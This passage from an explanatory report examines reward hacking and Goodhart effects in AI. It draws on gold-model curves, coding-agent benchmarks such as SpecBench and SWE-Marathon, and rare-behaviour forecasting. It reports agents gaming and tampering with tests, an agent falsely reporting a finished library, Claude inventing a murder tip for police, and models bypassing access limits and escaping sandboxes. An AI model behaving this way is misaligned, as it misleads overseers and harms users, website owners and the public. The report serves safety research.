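For example, suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The turning point is about 260 answers if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2. A developer who slightly misjudges the spread of wrong answers' scores can therefore be wrong about the safe amount of optimization by a factor of a thousand.

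### The curves in newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used it to choose from up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest true gain for any number of answers.

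That peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this law, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the best achievable gain by only 41%. The safe KL divergence also grows only with the logarithm of that number, so doubling the human feedback allows very little extra optimization. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to the data or to its square root. They barely distinguish the proposed law from growth with the plain logarithm, which fitted slightly better in some tests with noisy labels.

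A reward model can also be accurate on most answers and still fail when a system is optimized against it, because optimization selects the answers it rates highest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies that make mistakes on answers of different quality. When the mistakes were among the best answers, results looked acceptable at a small KL divergence and collapsed as it grew. Ranking the best answers correctly was enough for good results. Wang and colleagues describe similar declines in methods that drop the separate reward model and train a language model directly on people's preferences.

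The Chinese company DeepSeek observed the reversal while training a product. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. As the reward rose during training, the language model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage. For mathematics and programming, it checked answers by rule instead of using learned reward models. The published evidence for the reversal is a single chart, but it comes from a real training run without a gold model. The company could see the problem because it also measured a skill that the reward model did not score.

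Optimizing a proxy does not always lead to a reversal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible curves as optimization increases: true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. A short trial cannot distinguish the first two because both begin with a rise.

### More capable agents can fail suddenly

The gold-model curves bend gradually, so a developer who takes measurements along the way gets some warning. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases with little or no warning. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They then made the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging their neural networks. The true reward fell with five of the proxies, and with four of those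 it fell abruptly when the agents passed a capability threshold. The researchers call these abrupt changes phase transitions.

In one simulation, an agent controls cars joining a highway. The true objective includes short journeys for everyone, but the proxy uses the average speed of all cars instead. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge, because merging slows the more numerous cars on the highway. Suppose, as an invented example, that a merging car slows itself and 20 others to 55 miles an hour. If it stops on the ramp, the others travel at 60, and the average for all 21 rises to about 57. Nearly all the delay falls on the people in the stopped car, which is only one of the 21 cars in the average.

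Testing the smaller networks would not have revealed this, because they had never learned the trick. Checking that the proxy usually agrees with the true objective would not have been enough either, because the two were strongly correlated in most of the simulations.

The OpenAI experiment seems to point the other way. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiment compared only two model sizes, though, and Gao and his co-authors warned that their formulas might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model. Pan's agents were far simpler than language models, so their thresholds are a poor guide to where a modern agent would change its behaviour. But the thresholds do show that a successful test of one agent may not apply to its more capable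 successor.

### When to stop

The obvious remedy is to stop optimizing before the true reward peaks. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop for tasks in small simulated worlds, such as finding a route across a grid. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

The explanation is geometric. The agent's possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and each objective is a direction in that space. An agent that improves the proxy moves straight in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, and then slides along it. If the angle between the proxy and the true objective is less than 90°, the first stretch improves both, but the slide may improve only the proxy.

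Suppose a hiker wants to go north across a fenced field, but her compass may be wrong by up to 30°. She follows the compass until she reaches the fence, then walks along the fence. As long as each metre she walks takes her more than half a metre in the compass's direction, she is heading within 60° of that direction and therefore within 90° of true north, so she cannot be moving south. Once each metre takes her less than half a metre in the compass's direction, she might be moving south.

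The general rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its full rate, where θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true objective. For the hiker, θ is 30°, so the threshold is half the full rate. The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as continuing might reduce the reward under any one plausible objective. It also needs a reliable value for θ. If the real angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The payments company had a similar problem when it needed the failure rate to set its reserve.

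Other methods have similar gaps:

- A KL penalty worked like early stopping in OpenAI's experiment. Training settled at an earlier point on the same curve, and the curve itself got no better.
- Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point without knowing which answers are right. They fit two bell curves to the scores and assume that the higher-scoring group is the right one, so the method cannot help if the reward model prefers wrong answers on average.
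- Several reward models can vote. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier work found that this reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.
- Developers can collect new human judgements and retrain the reward model as they go. Gao and his co-authors calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same optimization into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final quality. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from ten to twenty.

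In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers need a fixed limit on optimization because nobody can locate a general-purpose AI system's breaking point in advance. That claim is too strong for narrow tasks, where OpenAI's formulas predicted results beyond the data used to choose them. But those predictions relied on gold scores, and the hiker's rule relies on a known limit to the compass's error. Developers have neither gold scores nor a known error limit for an assistant that does all kinds of work. The argument for a fixed limit is therefore reasonable, though it does not establish where to set one.

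### What a gold model cannot show

The gold-model experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model that gave the same ratings as the people giving feedback would have counted this as success. The gold model and its proxies may also make the same mistakes, in which case the experiment counts those mistakes as true quality and makes the decline look smaller than it is. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their law with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxies.

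The design also scores each answer immediately and on its own. It can catch later harms, such as savings lost on a bad business plan, only if the gold model gives the bad advice a low score based on the text alone. It misses harms that arise only from wide use.

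## Coding agents that pass the visible tests

Coding agents now write more code than anyone has time to read, so developers rely on automated tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The share of tests passed is a proxy for whether the program is correct, and an agent that can run the tests while it works can optimize for passing them.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading this proxy can be by giving coding agents 30 programming tasks. The tasks ranged in size from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating system kernel. The researchers' reference solutions were about 1,500 lines long for the parser and 110,000 for the kernel. Each task came with a written specification, visible tests that the agent could run as it worked, and held-out tests that it never saw.

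The visible tests check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features, as real users would, and the researchers intended them to add no requirements beyond the specification. They then calculated

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

One task was to build a database that answers SQL queries. One visible test might join a table of employees to a table of departments, another might group rows, and a third might filter the groups. A held-out test might need all three at once, for example to list the departments with an average salary above $50,000. Agents often wrote separate code for each command, and the grouping code could not access the columns that the joining code brought in. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out tests.

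### Larger programs have larger gaps

Nearly every agent came close to a perfect visible score, so that score barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest model had one.

The gap between visible and held-out pass rates was widest on the largest tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. A 100-point gap means that a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones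 divide easily into parts.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features. A program with 10 features has 45 pairs of features and 120 groups of three. With 40 features, it has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A developer who writes one test per feature writes four times as many tests for the larger program, which has about 17 times as many pairs that could go wrong.

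In SpecBench, the number of visible tests did not grow in proportion to the number of features. Tasks under 10,000 lines had an average of 53 visible tests and tasks above 25,000 lines had 54, although the reference solutions for the larger tasks were about nine times as long. The trend may therefore be due as much to sparse testing as to program size.

### A compiler that memorized the answers

One task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognized each test program and looked up the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests.

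Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. But a separate search program chose among the versions by their visible scores, so it picked the table.

More search did not reliably help, since the typical gap stayed above zero however long the agents worked, and the worst gaps often grew. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar pattern in an earlier study, where agents tried to speed up small programs used in training AI models. The agents could measure each program's speed on its own, but the true objective was to train a whole model faster. In 26% of tasks, the small program had improved after 10 steps without speeding up training. After 100 steps, the share was 58%.

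### Gaming or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap". They argue that a genuine solution should pass both sets of tests, because the specification already requires the features to work together and their reference solutions pass both. This is a good argument that the failing programs are defective, but it does not show that the agents were gaming the tests.

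Even without gaming, a program can score much lower on tests that combine features than on tests that use one. Suppose it handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It then passes 95% of the single-feature tests. It passes a test that combines eight features only if all eight work, which has a probability of 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so the gap is 29 points.

The researchers also inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the defective programs had features that were isolated from one another or mishandled unusual cases. They describe the SQL failure as a natural result of working through one feature at a time.

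The gap can also be a poor way to rank programs, because a program that fails everything has a gap of zero. The held-out score is a better guide to which one to use:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Compiler that memorized answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
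| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the last of these under human supervision, using a separate set of more than 900 test programs. Its gap came almost entirely from accepting invalid code, such as a call that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The 900 programs tested only whether valid code worked. In SpecBench, 61 of the 299 held-out compiler tests check for this kind of error, while the visible ones cover ordinary features such as arithmetic and loops. The held-out tests for this task therefore do more than combine features that the agent could already test.

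A controlled experiment at Microsoft gives better evidence that visible tests change what agents build. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive web table as a library, a set of parts that other programmers can reuse. The researchers had 222 tests, which operated the table through a demonstration page. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them.

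In another 12 runs the agents could run the tests, and in 11 they did. All 11 scored 221 or 222. But in seven of these, the agent had built some of the tested behaviour into the demonstration page, where other programmers could not reuse it. When the researchers disabled one library's code for resizing columns, all 29 resizing tests still passed. One agent delivered no library but reported that it had finished one. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain this, because the same agents built real libraries when they had no tests to aim at. The experiment covers only one task, though, and the agents did not tamper with the tests or see the test code.

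Errors can also accumulate when agents have no official tests to aim at. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, without telling them whether each stage passed its hidden tests. The agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked. About 95% of the time, agents that failed a stage went on to the next without noticing the error.

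Most of SpecBench's gap therefore probably comes from faulty work that the visible tests did not catch. Some may come from agents that could have done better but had no reason to once the tests passed. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features to the visible set, the gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could make the features work together when the tests required it. The same change increased the gap by 25 points on the C compiler task and made little difference on several others.

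### Exploits that earned nothing

Some agents try to cheat. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 combinations of agent and model five times on each of 20 large software tasks, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. In 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, the agent tried something that looked like an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work that contained one. None of those 132 submissions earned any reward. The rates ranged by model from 26% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 0.5% with Claude Opus 4.7 and none with MiniMax M2.7.

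One task was to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. A submission had to pass at least 3,000 tests and fail none. An agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro decided that doing this honestly was infeasible and wrote a script that would empty the existing tests and add 3,005 dummy ones. The grading system detected the tampering and gave the submission a score of zero.

The exploits failed because the researchers had prepared for them. Before release, they had other agents look for ways to cheat and fixed 12 exploits that those agents found. The grading system also checked for altered tools, copied answers and other signs of tampering. A company that trained agents with weaker checks might have rewarded some of the same behaviour.

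Reward hacking was also a minor cause of failure. Of 526 failed runs that the researchers classified, 42% produced code that didn't work, 31% ran out of time and 15% involved reward hacking. However, Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their audit could not detect an agent that fitted its program to the visible tests. The lack of successful exploits is therefore consistent with the large gaps in SpecBench.

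### Newer models

SpecBench's main tests used models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which are now several generations behind, but the gap has persisted in newer models. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 engineering tasks such as designing an electric aircraft. The models scored an average of 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases they could use while working. When asked to predict their hidden scores, they overestimated them by an average of 21 points, roughly the error they would have made by predicting no drop.

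Some hidden cases involve different conditions from the provided ones, so part of the drop may reflect harder problems. The provided cases were still useful for choosing among attempts. For the seven strongest models, picking the best of eight attempts by hidden score raised the result by 14 to 18 points, and picking by the provided cases raised it by about half as much.

Deliberate cheating seems to have risen and then fallen. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited successful runs on several benchmarks. One was SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents must change existing software. Of the passed tasks they compared, they confirmed cheating on 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra. Agents usually cheated by finding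 the official solution in the project's saved history. The researchers do not attribute the fall to better-behaved models, because the test set-ups differed and some may have blocked access to that history.

### Held-out tests as a remedy

A second set of tests can catch many failures before release. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), four models produced 644 software fixes that passed the usual tests, but 34% failed additional tests for other constraints on the solution. A company can add such a check by keeping some tests where its agents cannot read or run them.

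Agents are not yet reliable at writing those tests. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked agents to write tests for 165 applications from written specifications alone. The best agent's tests caught only 55% of the faults the researchers planted. Agents did much better on small programming-contest problems in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), where their tests caught about 95% of faulty programs, compared with 81% for the best existing method.

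Held-out tests can also be unfair. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), agents' tests often enforced requirements that were not in the specification. Human-made benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. In one task, the instructions showed a line that began with one space, but the hidden test required two. The official solution passed that test, so a reference solution that passes every test, like those in SpecBench, does not prove that the tests are fair.

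An agent that copies the official solution can pass any fair held-out test. Its user gets working software, but the score greatly overstates what the agent could do on a new problem. Catching this requires examining how the agent worked. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was very good at recognizing clear cases of reward hacking, and that held-out tests added little. But a judge looking for cheating might well approve a database that an agent built without cheating, even if its features do not work together.

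A held-out test set also becomes less reliable each time a team uses it to choose a winner. Suppose 50 programs would each pass half of all possible tests, and a team picks the one with the highest score on 100 held-out tests. If their scores vary independently, the winner will pass about 61 on average, and its lead over the expected 50 will be due to luck. The team needs fresh tests to estimate the winner's true pass rate.

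### How far the comparison with the fund holds

Selling crash insurance was most dangerous when four conditions held together, and SpecBench meets most of them. Developers measure the gain, a high score on the visible tests, at every step. The search program picks a version before anyone uses the software, and an agent in training would also collect its reward before then. In a real company, the customers or the programmers who inherit the code would bear much of the loss. If the company has only visible tests, nobody measures that loss in the meantime.

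But this loss is common enough to detect quickly. If a database has a 35% chance of passing each combined test, five independent tests have a 99.5% chance of exposing a failure. The developer only has to test the features together before release, whereas an investor in Capital Decimation Partners would have needed centuries of data to estimate the chance of a crash.

Held-out tests work for failures that are common and that someone has thought to test for. The 900 programs used to build Claude's C Compiler did not test whether it rejected invalid code, and tests of what a program does today can miss code that will be hard to change later. Held-out tests can also miss rare failures. SpecBench has an average of 93 held-out tests per task. Even if these were a random sample of real use, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, by the rule of three.

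## Rare behaviours that testing is too small to find

Held-out tests work well for finding a failure that happens one time in ten, but they are little help in finding a harmful answer that an AI model gives once in 10 million prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while publicly available models receive billions a day. A test of 10,000 prompts would have a 0.1% chance of catching the harmful answer, but at a billion prompts a day, the model would give it about 100 times daily. By the rule of three, the developer would need to test 30 million prompts without seeing the harmful answer to show that it occurs no more than once in 10 million.

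### Measuring how close a prompt comes to failing

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt vary. If someone asks it 10,000 times how to make a poison, it might refuse 9,999 times and give the instructions once. An ordinary test takes one answer per prompt, so it would almost certainly record this prompt as safe.

Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, instead estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that the prompt produces the harmful behaviour. Two prompts may both pass an ordinary test even if p is 1 in 10,000 for one and 1 in a billion for the other. The rule of three doesn't reflect this difference because it is based only on the number of failures.

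Researchers can measure p directly by collecting many answers to the same prompt and counting the harmful ones, but this takes far more answers when p is small. They can estimate p with less computation by choosing one specific harmful sentence in advance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can multiply the probabilities of the words in that sentence without waiting for the model to write it. This underestimates p, because the model can give the same instructions in many other wordings.

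Small probabilities also add up across many prompts. If 1,000 prompts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Blocking the worst prompt would not remove this risk, because no prompt is much worse than the others.

### Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts

Often a few prompts are far more likely than the rest to produce a rare behaviour, and a larger deployment is likely to include even riskier ones. A prompt's elicitation probability is its chance of producing the behaviour. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 prompts gives rough estimates of p(100) and p(1,000), but a developer who expects a million prompts needs p(1,000,000).

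Engineers have a similar problem when they estimate the size of a 100-year flood from a few decades of river records. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of only three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of cases above a high level shrinks exponentially as the level rises. Their method has four steps:

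1. Convert each p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but has no upper limit, whereas p cannot exceed 1.
2. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, 1/1,000 of the prompts score at least as high as the top one, 2/1,000 at least as high as the second, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares: ln(share) = b − as.
4. Extend the line beyond the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives s(n) = (ln n + b)/a.

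Converting the score back into a probability gives

p(n) = exp(−C/nᵏ)

where C = e^(−b/a) and k = 1/a. The quantity −ln p(n) therefore shrinks as a power of n.

Suppose that C is 64 and k is about 0.301 (invented numbers). Then −ln p(n) halves whenever n grows tenfold:

| Number of prompts (n) | −ln p(n) | Chance that the worst prompt in n gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
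| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 in 3 |

If all prompts followed this curve, about one answer in 110,000 would be harmful. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would have a 99% chance of finding no harmful answers, while a million prompts from users would produce about nine. But a developer who measured p for the test prompts could estimate the first two rows and extend the curve to the other rows.

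### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to make forecasts for much larger sets. They compared the results with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

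| Forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of any harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

Nearly three quarters of the time, the bell curve underestimated how bad the worst prompt would be, while the extreme-value method did so about a third of the time. The bell curve did badly because it relied on ordinary cases, which are a poor guide to extreme ones.

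The extreme-value forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases. Since the average error was a factor of 50, some of the others must have been wrong by factors of thousands. Forecasts based on larger tests were more accurate. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of 10 in 86% of cases.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence or keyword. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword. Their predictions of whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of its attempts were correct 75% of the time.

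They also tested 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular job, such as acting as a health assistant. Each prompt told the model what field to help in and what personality to have. The model then answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to approve a change that would temporarily shut it down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the sample had made the model prefer the bad option, the error rose to 14 points, only slightly better than the bell curve's 18. A model may also act differently when it has real work to finish than when it answers multiple-choice questions.

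A developer can use rough forecasts to decide where to look harder. Jones and colleagues forecast whether they would find a worse prompt by spending a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Their forecasts were right 63% of the time, and 79% when the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100. Always choosing the option that won more often would have been right 54% of the time.

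These results suggest the method is useful as a warning but too imprecise for exact risk estimates. If a forecast puts the risk at one in a million and is wrong by a factor of 50, the true risk may be one in 20,000. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion prompts from users would require a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the curve to continue that far, but checking would have required generating millions or billions of prompts.

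### When real use differs from the test

The method assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts people will send. A company can get close to this by sampling from past use or from a small public trial. But attackers change their prompts when they learn what works, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The test prompts then no longer match the ones people send, and the real risk can be far higher than the forecast, even if the fitted line matches the test results perfectly.

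A forecast can also fail when the sample is random. Suppose one real prompt in 10,000 is in a language that the developer's safety training missed, and the model answers such prompts harmfully half the time. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The results on the other prompts show no sign of the problem, so extrapolating from them does not reveal it. In a day with a billion prompts, the model would give 50,000 harmful answers.

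Developers can instead search for prompts that make a model misbehave, but Jones and colleagues note that these searches may find prompts too unusual for anyone to send and miss more likely ones. They also suggest updating the forecast with real prompts after release, which would make the sample more realistic and might give the developer time to act before the first serious failure.

None of this helps with a behaviour that nobody thought to define. Even for a known behaviour, measuring p is harder for an agent than for a chatbot. A researcher can safely ask a chatbot the same question 10,000 times, but can't let an agent fill in the same real police form 10,000 times to see how often it lies.

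### A false tip about an unsolved murder

On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved homicides. The model filled in the tip form as if it might have information about one of the murders listed there, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). It made up an eyewitness account and submitted it, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip to police*.

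The tip was marked as spam on the website and never reached the police. They learned of it only on October 7, when Anthropic told them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). By then the tip had been in the records for 81 days.

Part of the delay probably came from the order of Anthropic's search. In July, the company began reviewing transcripts of what its models had done. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) explains that it started with cybersecurity tests, then widened the review to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It looked first for break-ins as serious as those it had already disclosed, and later for milder cases. That order makes sense for a company short of time, but it could easily leave a false tip to the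 police unreviewed for weeks.

Anthropic published its findings on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Besides submitting sensitive forms, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on the pages it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins.

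In a statement published by Fortune, Philadelphia police said, "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers," and called on technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reported that police officials later met Anthropic's representatives.

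The harm from this tip can reasonably be called "minimal", but Anthropic had no control over the spam label. A more convincing account might have wasted several days of a detective's time or given a family false hope. Those harms would have fallen on other people, as many of the losses from selling crash insurance do.

### Why the agents kept going

In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Users often want persistence, because an agent that finds another route when it hits a broken link finishes more tasks than one that gives up. A score based on finished tasks can therefore reward harmful workarounds as well as harmless ones, unless someone also checks how the agent finished.

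Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that training that penalizes only detected violations can favour agents that break the rules when they would not be caught and otherwise comply.

According to a 2026 summary of the report, posted on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, Anthropic thinks it could have avoided some of the failures by stating clearly in the test tasks what Claude was allowed to do and which systems it could contact. The company added that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and on classifiers, programs that try to recognize harmful actions.

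Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations and plans to keep it off until it has confirmed that its new monitoring tools reliably catch these behaviours. Rijo reports that the tools blocked every case the company described. Turning off access protects the owners of real websites, but it may make tests less representative of real use, because an agent that works on copies of websites may meet fewer strange forms and broken pages than one on the open internet.

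### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's October report gave no rate for any of these behaviours. Rijo points out that it omitted the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. Even with those numbers, a rate could mislead, as an earlier search by the company illustrates.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among them.

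Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. The review was feasible partly because an AI model did the reading, which no team of people could have done in a few weeks.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is roughly 2,500 times lower because most of the added transcripts came from situations where a break-in was unlikely or impossible. Neither rate is a good estimate for real use, because all four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet although its instructions described an offline simulation.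 The trials were not independent, so the search can establish much less about other conditions than the number of transcripts suggests.

The search is good evidence that similar break-ins were rare in the transcripts it covered, provided that the first scan and Claude's review seldom missed one. It found the four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring, but four cases are too few to rule out that the review misses a substantial share of unfamiliar ones.

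### What user reports can add

Users encounter situations that a company's own tests do not include. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a collection of 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. Its creators gathered posts from sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and Hacker News, a technology forum. An AI model sorted the reports into 14 categories of misbehaviour. The reports also carry a rating of the harm:

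| Severity | Meaning | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor | Recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant | Real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | Rating missing or unreadable | 27 | 0.7% |

The most common specific complaint was overeagerness, where an agent does more than its user wanted. It appeared in 43.4% of reports, and destructive actions such as deleting files appeared in 17.2%. A report can belong to several categories.

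The creators' essay of the same title describes the collection as more than 3,000 examples of reward hacking, with losses ranging from minor annoyance to thousands of dollars. This is a very broad use of the term, since only 6.0% of the reports carry the specific label "reward hacking". The essay opens with a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test and gained unauthorized access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It argues that most losses have been small only because people still give agents small jobs. This is plausible, but the collection cannot be used to test it because it does not compare harm across jobs of different sizes.

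The 3.4% is the share of reports rated severe, not the share of agents' tasks that end in severe harm. Calculating the rate per task would require the total number of tasks the agents performed, which the collection does not include. The rate would be about one in 8,300 if the 121 severe reports came from a million tasks, and about one in 8.3 million if they came from a billion. The collection's creators also warn that they have not verified the reports.

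Even the share of severe cases may be wrong, because people choose what to post. Suppose agents cause 10,000 harmless mishaps and 100 severe ones, and users report 1% of the harmless ones and half of the severe ones. That gives 100 harmless reports and 50 severe ones, so a third of the reports are severe, although only about 1% of the mishaps were. Reports could also understate the share of severe cases if companies keep their worst losses private.

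The reports are still useful for finding kinds of failure that a developer has not considered. A single believable account of an agent deleting a customer's backups is enough reason to test for that behaviour, however rare it is. But users can report only the harm they notice. Even if thousands of companies had adopted the payments agent's shortcut last month, the reports might not mention it until somebody lost $2 million.

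## Coding tools that speed up work and then slow it down

A program can pass all its tests and still be hard to change. One reason is technical debt, which means shortcuts that save time now but make later changes slower or riskier. For example, a programmer might type the sales tax rate into 40 places in an online shop's code instead of storing it once. The shop works, but when the rate changes, somebody has to find all 40. The programmer Ward Cunningham coined the term "technical debt" in 1992. According to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), he compared shipping code that isn't quite right to going into debt, with interest due on every later change. The paper also cites research in which developers wasted an average of 23% of their time on technical debt.

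AI coding tools could add to this debt by producing more code than anyone has time to tidy up. The slowdown would build up over months, so a short trial would mostly show the time saved.

### What happened to 806 projects that adopted Cursor

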